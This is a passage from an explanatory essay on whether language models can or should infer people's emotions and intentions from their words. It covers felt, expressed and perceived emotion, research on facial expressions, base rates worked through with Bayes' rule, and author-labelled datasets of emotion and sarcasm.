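# Should Language Models Attribute Emotions and Intentions to People from Their Words?

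## What it means to attribute an emotion or an intention

To attribute an emotion to someone is to say or assume that the person has it, for example that a friend is hurt or that a customer on the phone is furious. Attributing an intention means making the same kind of claim about what the person means or plans. People do both constantly, drawing on faces, voices, shared history and words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do both too, often using only the words.

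Attempts to make computers recognise emotion are older than chatbots. They belong to affective computing, a field that shares its name with a book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. Much of the early work on text aimed only to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, lists nine kinds of task that now go by the name of emotion recognition. The first covers three questions about a tweet by Sara: what Sara feels, what a reader called Li thinks Sara feels, and what Sara is trying to convey. Much of the dispute over whether machines can read emotions depends on which of these questions someone has in mind.

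### One message, three claims

Suppose a man asks his partner whether he can skip her sister's dinner to watch a football match. She texts back, "Fine. Do whatever you want." He pastes the exchange into a chatbot and asks what is going on. The chatbot might say "the text reads as resigned", or it might say "she is angry" or "she wants you to back down".

"The text reads as resigned" is a claim about expressed emotion, which is what the words convey by their ordinary meaning, whatever their author feels. The evidence for it is how speakers of the language use and understand such words, which anyone can learn without meeting her. Punctuation also affects how a message reads. Feeney (2015), writing for *Time*, contrasts "Fine." with "Fine!" and describes an experiment with 126 undergraduates in which a closing full stop made text messages seem insincere. Celia Klin, the psychologist who led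 that work, told Binghamton University that a full stop also changes how readers understand one-word replies, whether yes, no or maybe. *Read. This. Slowly* (2025) attributes this to readers' expectation that every part of a message has a point. If grammar does not require the full stop, they take it as deliberate, and as a sign of finality and abruptness. In the dinner message, grammar does require the full stop after "Fine", since it separates two sentences, so if the message seems cold, the full stop after "want" is the likelier cause. The experiments on one-word replies therefore support the resigned reading only weakly.

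"She is angry" is a claim about felt emotion, meaning what she actually feels. Other readers' opinions are much weaker evidence here. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, holds that no objective method measures a person's subjective experience, and that the only way to learn about it is to ask the person. Her answer could be mistaken or evasive, but it is the usual evidence. She may say that she was furious, or that she was typing in a lift and did not mind about the dinner.

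"She wants you to back down" is a claim about what she hopes to bring about. The relevant evidence is her own account of her aim, how she has used the phrase before, and what she does if he goes to the match. Anger would not show that she wants him to back down, because an angry person may prefer an evening alone. She could also want it while calm, having learned that a short answer gets results.

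Perceived emotion is the emotion that a reader thinks the writer has. If the man thinks she is angry, that is a fact about him. Ten friends who read the message might all agree with him. That would show how the message comes across, but they could still be wrong about what she feels.

### How often the three come apart

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected data on felt, expressed and perceived emotions. They gathered 7,200 social media posts, each combining text and a picture, from 1,101 people. The writers reported which emotions the underlying event had given them and, separately, which emotions the post expressed. Other people then read 1,440 of the posts and tried to reconstruct the writers' answers. By the writers' accounts, the main felt emotion and the main expressed emotion differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% where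 the post expressed joy to 15% where it expressed disgust. The emotions that writers felt but left out were usually negative, and writers rarely added a negative emotion they had not felt.

So felt and expressed emotion usually match, at least in posts like these. But the writers had picked the posts to fit an emotion the researchers asked for, and the two may match less well in a curt text to a partner. Some writing conceals emotion well. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) describes a search for sentences by angry writers from which readers did not infer anger.

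Studies of this kind depend on who supplies the label. A first-party label comes from the author or speaker, and a third-party label comes from anyone else, human or machine. Whether a first-party label reports felt emotion depends on the question asked. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat authors' labels as evidence of their "private states", but they asked each author to mark every emotion they believed their post expressed. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday picture on a miserable day could truthfully tick "joy". Third-party labels also depend on the question. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2017) wrote separate instructions for rating the emotion a writer expresses and the emotion a text evokes in an average reader. The guilt the man feels on reading "Fine" is an emotion evoked in a reader, and it is not evidence of what she feels.

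### Emotion and its neighbours

Psychologists do not agree on what an emotion is. Scherer mentions a review that had gathered more than a hundred definitions by 1981. He defines an emotion as a fairly short episode that begins when someone evaluates an event as important to them. The body reacts, the face and voice change, and the person becomes ready to act and has a subjective experience of the emotion. Scherer uses "feeling" only for that experience.

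People often confuse emotion with several other states, which Scherer separates by how long they last and what sets them off. A mood is diffuse and weak, may last for days, and often has no obvious cause. An attitude is a lasting view of a thing or person. An interpersonal stance is the manner someone takes in a particular exchange, such as polite, distant or cold, and people may adopt one for strategic reasons. The woman's anger about the dinner would be an emotion, feeling low all week would be a mood, and her dislike of football would be an attitude. Coldness towards her partner would be a stance, which she could keep up without feeling angry. These boundaries are not firm, and Nicole Rust, in a 2026 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that the American Psychological Association gives two definitions of mood, one of which is a short-lived emotional state.

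Sentiment analysis is the practice of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral, or by the emotion it expresses. In its commonest form it concerns an attitude towards some target: does Sara like the new phone? Many systems in fact measure only how emotional the wording is, as Mohammad notes, and that works tolerably for phone reviews and badly for film reviews, where the grim vocabulary may belong to the plot. (European law gives "emotion recognition" a narrower meaning, which it ties to biometric data such as a person's voice.)

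Researchers who would rather not choose among emotion words often use two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and activation, or arousal, is how calm or excited the person is. In Rust's examples, excited and relaxed are both pleasant but differ in activation, while distressed matches excited in activation but is unpleasant. Resignation and fury are both unpleasant but far apart in activation, which is a large part of why the dinner message is hard to interpret. According to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), activation comes across mainly in the sound of speech, while valence is more closely tied to the words. A text message has no sound, so a reader can be fairly sure that the sender of "Do whatever you want" is unhappy and still have little basis for deciding whether they are resigned or furious.

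Intention differs from all of these. Emotions prepare people to act, and Scherer counts that readiness as part of the emotion, but being ready to lash out is not the same as planning to. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a standard scheme in which a person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and forms intentions about how to get from the first state to the second. Some of those intentions are to be understood, and others are to achieve something beyond that. "She wants you to back down" attributes a desire to her and suggests that she wrote the message to fulfil it.

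### Who asks, and about whom

Language models make such claims in three different settings. In the simplest, the model is answering the person who wrote the words. Suppose the woman types "Fine. Do whatever you want" to a coding assistant that has just asked her, for the third time, which of two file layouts she prefers. She may be annoyed, or she may simply be giving permission. The model can consult the earlier conversation or ask her.

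When a man shows a chatbot a text from his partner, she is not there to explain what she meant, and the model has only his side of the story as context. Any emotion or intention it attributes to her is a third-party label, and he may act on it that evening.

An organisation may also have a model score many people at once, such as callers to a helpline, employees who fill in a survey, or everyone who posted about a new policy. It then matters whether the result describes the group or its members. Mohammad observes that statistical inferences tend to be more reliable with a lot of data, and that systems that make predictions about one person often have very little data on that person and rely on data from groups instead. A weekly chart of complaints can still be roughly accurate when the model misreads many messages, as long as the errors do not all lean the same way, but an error in one employee's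 score is not offset by errors in other people's.

### Attribution without saying so

"You sound frustrated" is a stated attribution. A model may also attribute an emotion without stating it, by apologizing or using shorter sentences. *Aura* (2026) describes a system built to do this. It tracks the user's face through a webcam, keeps a running estimate of their emotional state, and adjusts the answer while the model is still writing it, for instance by switching to simpler language or adding an example. If the system mistakes concentration for confusion, the user sees an easier reply but no stated attribution to correct.

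Ordinary chatbots have no such module, so it is harder to tell whether they are making silent attributions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that opening a question with a first-person statement of emotion usually changed average accuracy only a little, by amounts that varied with the task, the model and the emotion. These changes are weak evidence that the model had inferred anything about the user, because changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's answers for many reasons.

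In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the emotion of a user's message from a model's internal activity while it wrote its reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), longest for anger and fear. The tone of the reply matched some emotions more often than others. The small model Qwen3-4B answered joyful messages in a joyful tone about 81% of the time and sad ones in a sad tone about 56% of the time, but it answered angry ones in an angry tone only about 18% of the time. A calm reply can still be a response to anger, and perhaps a good one.

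This result has two limits. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Also, another language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned the "emotion of the message" labels, and no writer was consulted. One sample message in the paper, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled "sadness". The probes therefore recover something closer to expressed emotion, as another model judges it, than to anything a user felt.

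### Where a model's reading comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In much of that text, people describe one another, as in novels, advice columns, and forum threads where someone posts a partner's message and strangers explain what it means. Andreas argues that learning to predict text pushes a model towards representing the people who wrote it, since what someone will write next depends on what they believe and want. He illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author, each with different beliefs. He trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without telling it who wrote each one. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state after five statements.

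Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without star ratings or any other sentiment labels. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. On film reviews, it matched the reviewers' scores, reduced to good or bad, 92% of the time. When the researchers fixed that unit at either extreme, the network wrote correspondingly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

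In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models short scenes, each followed by the words "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability they assigned to each of 135 emotion words. In a related test on longer scenes, the largest Llama model picked the right emotion 15.2% of the time and the right one of six broad families 87.1% of the time. "Right" here means the emotion that another model, GPT-4o, was told to write about. The model's answers also changed with the kind of person it was told to speak as. When speaking as a physically disabled person, it mislabelled 26.5% of all the emotions as "frustration". Given the dinner message, such a model will spread its probabilities over resignation, annoyance, anger and other emotions. The spread reflects how people have written about messages like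 hers, since the model has no other information about this woman unless someone supplies it.

Developers then train the model further on answers that people, or other models, have rated. This shapes how it talks about feelings, including whether it opens with sympathy and how confident it sounds. A rater can judge whether "it sounds like she's hurt" is a kind and sensible thing to say, but usually can't check whether she was hurt.

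A classifier trained on labelled emotions attributes emotions more directly. Developers collect examples, label each one, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. El-Tawil and colleagues, for example, trained speech and text models on a podcast collection of 151,654 segments rated by outside listeners. Such a model returns only a score for activation and a score for valence. Because its labels came from listeners, it learns to predict perceived emotion. By contrast, a language model can answer in any words, consider the story of the sister's dinner, and offer two readings when it would be rash to offer only one.

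The two methods overlap in practice, because a user can instruct a language model to return one label from a fixed list. Zhang and Zhong compared plain prompting with a trained probe on seven categories. With the smallest model they tested, prompting matched the reference label 51% of the time and the probe 72%. With an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures were 79% and 81%, so prompting the larger model recovered most of what the probe could extract.

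## Can outward signs show what a person feels?

Psychologists were debating whether outward signs can show what a person feels long before language models existed. The debate has mostly been about faces, such as whether a scowl shows anger or a smile shows happiness. Many current objections to emotion-reading machines come from this research, including objections to machines that don't analyze faces.

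### Three accounts of emotion

Basic emotion theory, which draws mainly on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions evolved, each with a characteristic expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Anger goes with a scowl, in which the brows draw together and the lips tighten. Proponents accept that angry people don't always scowl, because people may hide what they feel or follow display rules, a culture's norms about which emotions to show and when. But the theory predicts that people scowl often enough when angry, and seldom enough otherwise, for an observer to recognise anger from a scowl.

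People's ability to hide their feelings has a physical basis. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, describe two systems of nerves that move the face, one involuntary and one voluntary. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but do not smile at a pleasant event, while others smile at pleasant events but cannot do so on request. In most people the two systems work together, so facial expressions probably rarely reflect feeling alone.

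Appraisal theory starts from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is new, pleasant, or in the way of something they want. According to Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, particular evaluations directly produce particular elements of an expression, so there is no reason to expect the whole "anger face" to appear at once. A sudden setback might raise the brows and then lower them, while an expected one might only lower them. The observer first estimates from the expression how the person sees the situation, then chooses a word such as "angry" or "frustrated". If this is right, a facial movement is better evidence of an evaluation than of a named emotion.

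The theory of constructed emotion, proposed by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, holds that "anger" names a wide variety of episodes that share no single pattern in the face or body. What a person does in anger depends on the situation and their goals, so one angry person scowls, another laughs and a third sits still. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) shows a close-up of a woman with her eyes pinched tight and her mouth wide open, apparently screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Most psychologists would agree that context changes how a face looks to us. Barrett goes further and proposes that a facial movement gets its emotional meaning only from the other signals around it.

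In all three accounts, people can be angry without scowling and scowl without being angry. The accounts differ on how common these cases are and what causes them. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a book review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two psychologists contradict each other much less than they seem to think. For someone who only wants to know whether a scowling person is angry, how often these cases occur matters more than why.

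### The 2019 review and its four tests

Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak (2019) reviewed those frequencies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which examines what they call the common view, that an observer can readily infer a person's emotion from the face. The four co-authors' work ranges from neuroscience and child development to virtual humans and computer vision. Adolphs and Pollak had run experiments that treated posed scowls as the expression of anger, and the review includes those experiments among its examples of a flawed approach.

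To infer an emotion from a facial movement, they argue, one needs evidence of four kinds:

- Reliability: people scowl in a large share of the episodes in which they are angry.
- Specificity: people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalisability: both patterns hold across studies, settings and populations.
- Validity: the person really is angry, judging by something other than the scowl.

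For the first two they used a scale on which 70% to 90% counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. (The EU's AI Act later gave limited reliability, specificity and generalisability as reasons for concern about emotion recognition.)

The best evidence on reliability was a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 76 earlier studies covering 4,487 people. Researchers had exposed people to something likely to evoke one of the six emotions and recorded their faces. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of the emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for single emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The commonly cited figure for anger is that people scowl about 30% of the time, which *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not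 stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) takes from the review. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) later found an average co-occurrence of only .13 for complete expressions, and .23 when partial ones were also counted.

In two field studies of judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many people take for the mark of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

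The review had much less evidence on specificity. Most studies do not report how often an expression occurs without its emotion, so the review lists specificity for adults in developed countries as "unknown". It does cite individual failures, since people can produce Duchenne smiles on purpose and often smile to signal submission or friendliness. But the lack of data does not show that scowls are common in people who are not angry.

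To test generalisability properly, researchers would need to record spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that had done so. Researchers had instead asked people there to interpret photographs. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face for a threat to attack. The Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania, called scowling faces angry 65% of the time when free to use their own words, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. The two studies in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

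The results of such research depend heavily on the method. In one large meta-analysis, Barrett points out, 95% of the studies had people choose from a short list of options. Western participants gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, and participants from less similar cultures about 72%. When people can use their own words, they say that a scowling person is sad, hungry or concentrating. These experiments measure the emotion people perceive, not what the scowling person felt.

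The authors write that studies "almost never" address validity. No bodily measurement can independently confirm what a face seems to show. In anger, for example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and brain-imaging patterns differ from study to study. Researchers therefore usually ask people what they feel, so at best most of this work shows how well faces match what people say they feel.

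Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile, but they accept that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. According to a Northeastern University article, Barrett calls it futile to gauge emotion from the face alone. That claim goes further than the review's evidence, which shows a weak link between expressions and emotions and includes little on how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion.

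### What professional actors do with their faces

Emotions produced in a laboratory may be too weak to cause a clear scowl. Le Mau and colleagues instead studied 604 published photographs of professional actors, each playing a short, detailed scenario. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people read the scenarios and rated them for 13 emotions, and three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

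The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, much like the angry people in the earlier studies. About half of all their scowls occurred in scenarios with some other emotional meaning. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate levels of both reliability and specificity. Stronger scenarios did not produce more typical expressions. They made the expressions less specific, possibly because dramatic situations tend to evoke several emotions at once.

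Two more groups rated the faces, one with the scenarios and one without. On average, ratings of a face with its scenario correlated .74 with ratings of the scenario alone and .56 with ratings of the face alone. The written scenario had more influence than the face on which emotion people saw, though the face also had some.

The study may be weak evidence about felt emotion. Nobody asked the actors what they felt, and Dawel and colleagues argue that posed expressions cannot test how feelings show on the face, since there may be no feeling to compare them with. The study is better evidence about expressed emotion. Actors, whose job is to make emotions visible, use many different faces for the same emotion and the same face for different emotions.

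### The case for informative expression

In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) use the same numbers to defend the link. They argue that the association Durán and Fernández-Dols found is up to 50% larger than a typical effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses excluded studies that followed the same person across situations, as well as studies of "amusement" that could have counted as happiness. Including these studies, they say, would make the association stronger.

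Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A correlation of .30 is respectable for a psychological theory, since behaviour has many causes and few of them predict it well. But at .30, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is very little help in deciding whether a particular employee is angry.

A more ambitious reply is that the review tested too simple a version of the idea. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner wrote a companion article, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises on its *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* page. They count more than 20 emotions, which people express through the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. Matching a single face to one of six words leaves out most of that. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Daniel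 Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They look for the distinct signal in several channels at once, including gaze, touch, head movements and how an expression changes over time.

The defenders also have a long record of experiments. A 2014 article co-authored by Keltner, replying to a newspaper piece by Barrett, cites nearly 200 replications of the finding that people in very different cultures match faces to emotion words from a list. It also cites a study in which people in rural India and the United States described the faces in their own words and still agreed, and more than 100 studies of spontaneous expression. The matching studies test only what emotion people see in a face. The studies of spontaneous expression are the ones relevant to what a person feels, and the later meta-analyses pooled studies of this kind.

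Newer work uses far more data. Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, applied machine learning to videos of real events such as weddings and sporting competitions. They linked expressions to situations, which don't establish what a person feels, since a wedding guest may be miserable. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring feelings. It describes an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan with 45,231 videos of people's reactions, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. This is good evidence that facial expressions follow some pattern, but a pattern found across 45,000 videos may be too weak to show what the person in any one of them feels.

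The most favourable figures come from tennis. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compares each player with themselves over many points of a match. The intensity of the emotion and of its expression correlated .58 after won points and .64 after lost ones, about double the figure from the meta-analyses. After won points, each one-step rise in emotional intensity roughly doubled the odds of a visible positive expression, whether the players or outside coders judged the expression. The link is probably this strong partly because comparing players with themselves removes the difference between stoical and demonstrative people, and partly because everybody knows who won the point, so the expression only has to show how strongly the player feels about it.

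This would not surprise Barrett and colleagues, who also recommend following individuals across many situations and combining many weak signs. In a 2025 review of the dispute, Dawel and colleagues describe general agreement that some expressions accompany some emotions more often than they would by chance, but call the relationship "weak and variable". They add that two-thirds of face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020 used pictures from just four sources, and that these pictures were mostly posed. Much of what researchers call accurate recognition is therefore agreement among viewers about which emotion a person was posing.

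### Why "angry people often do it" is not enough

Suppose someone establishes that angry people often send curt replies. It does not follow that a curt reply probably comes from an angry person. The two statements run in opposite directions, and Bayes' rule gives the way from one to the other:

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{curt}) = \frac{P(\text{curt} \mid \text{angry}) \times P(\text{angry})}{P(\text{curt})}$$

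The left side is the chance that the sender of a curt reply is angry. Calculating it requires the share of angry people who write curtly, the base rate of anger among senders, and how common curt replies are overall, including those from people who are not angry.

As an invented example, suppose partners send each other 1,000 messages, 100 of them while angry. If 60% of those 100 are curt, that makes 60 curt messages. The other 900 come from people who are not angry but may be busy, tired or naturally brief. If 20% of these are curt, that makes another 180. So 60 of the 240 curt messages, or 25%, come from someone angry. Curtness raises the chance of anger from 10% to 25%, but a reader who concludes "she's angry" from each curt message would be wrong three times out of four.

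The table changes one thing at a time. All its numbers are invented.

| Sign | Anger before reading | Angry senders who write it | Other senders who write it | Chance of anger after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply, ordinary day | 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Curt reply, just after a quarrel | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| "I'm furious with you" | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | about 92% |

The same curt reply is weak evidence of anger on an ordinary day and fairly good evidence after a quarrel. The last row matters more for the argument about faces. Only one angry sender in ten writes "I'm furious with you", so the phrase would fail the reliability test badly as a sign of anger. It is still convincing when it appears, because hardly anyone who isn't angry writes it. Low reliability means that the phrase's absence is almost no evidence against anger, since the chance of anger among messages without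 it is still about 9%.

It follows that the 30% figure for scowling cannot by itself show that scowls are a poor sign of anger. That depends on how often people scowl for other reasons, which most studies did not record. The actors' photographs do allow a rough estimate. Anger scenarios made up 128 of the 604, or 21%, and about half of the scowls came from them, so seeing a scowl raised the chance of an anger scenario from about 21% to about 50%. That is a real gain in information and still no better than a coin toss. (The two directions are easy to confuse. A diagram in the 2019 review defines "positive predictive value" as the probability that an angry person is scowling, when the term means the probability that a scowling person is angry.)

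Bayes' rule also shows how combining channels could help the defenders' case. In the invented example, angry people are three times as likely as others to write curtly, so a curt message raises the odds of anger from 1:9 to 3:9. Two more signs of the same strength would raise the odds to 27:9, a 75% chance of anger, even though each sign is weak alone. But this works only if the signs are independent once one knows whether the person is angry. A short answer, a missing greeting and a missing emoji could all come from typing in a lift, and a reader who counts them as three pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

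### From faces to words

None of this research tested wording. The 2019 review is about faces, so it does not settle whether a text can show what its author feels. Someone who cites it against a program that reads messages is relying on an analogy that holds only in part.

The biggest difference between words and facial expressions is that words have conventional meanings. "I'm hurt that you'd rather watch football" names the emotion and gives the reason for it, which no facial expression can do. A reader who knows English can understand the sentence without a theory of emotion. The sentence conveys expressed emotion, which may be all anyone needs for many purposes, such as answering a complaint.

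On the other hand, words are easier to control than faces. The review describes an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which young children expected a reward but unwrapped something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. In front of the adult who had given it to them, they made themselves smile and said thank you, but they also slumped, looked down and made negative remarks about the present. Someone who read only "thank you" would have missed the disappointment. Adults have had longer to practise, and they can also use irony, as in "Great, another meeting", where "great" means the opposite.

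The four tests also apply to wording, though the results differ. On reliability, text scores much higher than faces, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Bagdon and colleagues' writers said the main emotion they felt was also the main one they expressed in about 90% of posts, while the predicted face appeared in 22% of episodes. The face researchers started from an emotion and looked for the sign, whereas those writers had all agreed to post about an emotional event. Their count would miss anyone who was angry and wrote nothing, or wrote only "ok". A fair comparison would study people while they were angry and examine whatever they wrote.

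Some phrases indicate a particular feeling much more specifically than others. "Do whatever you want" can come from someone who is angry or resigned, or from someone who has no preference between two file layouts. People who aren't angry have far fewer reasons to write "I'm furious with you", although they may do so as a joke or when quoting someone else. Asking whether text in general reveals emotion therefore makes little sense. A system could be right to trust explicit statements and wrong to infer anything from a curt reply, and a single accuracy figure for both would hide the difference.

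Nobody expects English phrases to be universal, so generalisability here means only that a reading holds for the people whose messages the system will receive. Conventions differ by age, region and family. Some emotion categories, such as *gigil*, the urge to squeeze something cute, have no everyday English name. Cultures also differ in how readily people explain behaviour by inner states. According to Barrett and colleagues, the Himba of Namibia and the Hadza are more likely than Westerners to assume that other people's minds are inaccessible, and may describe a wide-eyed face as just "looking". A model that responds to every message with a guess about feelings therefore follows a custom that some of its users may not share.

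Text has its clearest advantage on validity, because researchers usually measure felt emotion by the person's own report, which is also made of words. These reports are imperfect, since people can be unaware of an emotion, and some, with a condition called alexithymia, cannot put their emotions into words. Messages can be less candid than confidential questionnaires, where people have little to gain by pretending, because someone writing to a partner may want to spare them, punish them or win the argument. Even so, if the woman in the dinner example had written "I'm hurt", her partner would have the same kind of evidence that researchers collect. But "Fine. Do whatever you want" does not report a feeling. To conclude from it that she is angry, a chatbot has to make the same sort of inference as an observer who sees a scowl, and it needs to know how often she writes that way when nothing is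 wrong.

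## Emotion in written text: the author's answer and the reader's guess

To test whether anyone can tell what emotion a writer's words express, researchers need texts labeled with the correct emotion. In most collections, strangers label the texts after reading them. A few research groups have asked the writers instead, and the two sets of labels differ often enough to change what a good test score means.

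### How a dataset gets its labels

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of about 58,000 short Reddit comments, shows the usual procedure. Three raters read each comment and, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", ticked every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If no two agreed on any emotion, two more raters read the comment. The raters did not see who had written it or which forum it came from. At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, and at least three did for 31%. They agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness.

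One of the sample comments, "Guilty of doing this tbph", is labeled "remorse". The raters had no way to find out whether the writer was sorry or was joking about a habit that everyone in the thread shared.

Developers then usually merge the raters' answers into one by majority vote. If two raters see remorse and one sees amusement, the dataset records remorse. Emily Öhman and Anna Koufakou, in *Proceedings of Computational Affective Science (CAS) @ LREC 2026*, object that this treats disagreement as noise, and they train classifiers on the share of votes for each emotion instead. Their classifiers better reflect how divided the readers were, but the vote shares still record readers' judgments rather than what the author felt.

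A program trained and tested on such labels scores well if its answers match the raters'. If the raters all took a sarcastic "Great, another meeting" for joy, the test would count "joy" as correct and "annoyance" as an error, whatever the writer meant. The score is appropriate for a program meant to predict how a comment will strike readers, which is useful to someone checking the tone of an announcement. It is misleading when a company quotes it as evidence that its product can detect how customers feel.

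Using several language models as raters does not help. In the same proceedings, Farida Said and Jeanne Villaneau describe labelling 2,106 passages from interviews in which French-speaking children talked about the roles of parents. A statistical method that estimates each labeller's accuracy from its agreement with the others put GPT-5.2 at 90.7% on valence. Against experts' labels for 500 of the passages, its accuracy was 71.0%. The models shared a tendency to call passages neutral, so they agreed with one another even when they were wrong. (The experts were outsiders too, so even the lower figure measures agreement with readers.)

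### Sarcasm, and how to score a guess

Sarcasm is a good first case for comparing readers' guesses with authors' answers, because people usually know whether they were being sarcastic. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) distinguish intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which the audience sees. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets from their own accounts. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it plainly. One user's sarcastic tweet thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had berated them there and accused them of lying about a flight.

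For a test set of 459 tweets, three annotators per tweet judged whether it was sarcastic, and the majority decided:

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The readers were right about 383 tweets, or 83%. Most of the tweets were sincere, so someone who called every tweet sincere would have been right about 81%. Researchers therefore use measures that are harder to inflate.

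Precision is the share of the readers' "sarcastic" verdicts that were correct, here 61 of 111, or .55. Recall is the share of the truly sarcastic tweets that the readers found, 61 of 87, or .70. A cautious reader who speaks up only about obvious cases gets high precision and low recall, and a suspicious one gets the reverse. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times .55 \times .70}{.55 + .70} \approx .62$$

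Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If the authors and readers had handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions as in the table, they would still have agreed on about 66% of the tweets. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{.834 - .660}{1 - .660} \approx .51$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed less with one another, with kappas between .36 and .39 for each pair, so the vote probably removed some individual mistakes.

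Nearly half of the sarcasm that readers saw was therefore not intended, and they missed 30% of the sarcasm that was intended. In ordinary use, an even larger share of their "sarcastic" verdicts would probably be wrong. The researchers had asked for one sarcastic tweet in four, and after they discarded unclear cases, 19% of the tested tweets were sarcastic. If only 5% of someone's tweets were sarcastic and readers made errors at the same rates, only about 22% of their "sarcastic" verdicts would be right. The same base-rate problem makes a curt reply weak evidence of anger.

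Programs did much worse. Oprea and Magdy tested several that had set records on older sarcasm datasets, with F1 scores as high as .87. On tweets labelled by their own authors, the best score was .36. That program found 79% of the intended sarcasm, but about three in four of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were not intended that way. The older datasets had mostly relied on hashtags such as #sarcasm, outside annotators, or both. In one, annotators who read the tweets without their hashtags judged 58% of those that had carried a sarcasm hashtag to be sincere. Authors may add the hashtag because the words alone would not convey the sarcasm.

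These programs predate chatbots. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) reports that GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, reached an accuracy of about .70 and an F1 of about .75 on a Reddit dataset, behind most of the simpler programs built for the task. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its scores cannot be compared with the .36 because the texts, the labels and the share of sarcasm all differ.

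### Asking 123 people about their own posts

Li and colleagues made the fullest direct comparison for emotion. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, balanced as far as possible by age, gender and race, who supplied 729 of their own posts from the past year. The participants ticked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, using the 28 categories of *GoEmotions*.

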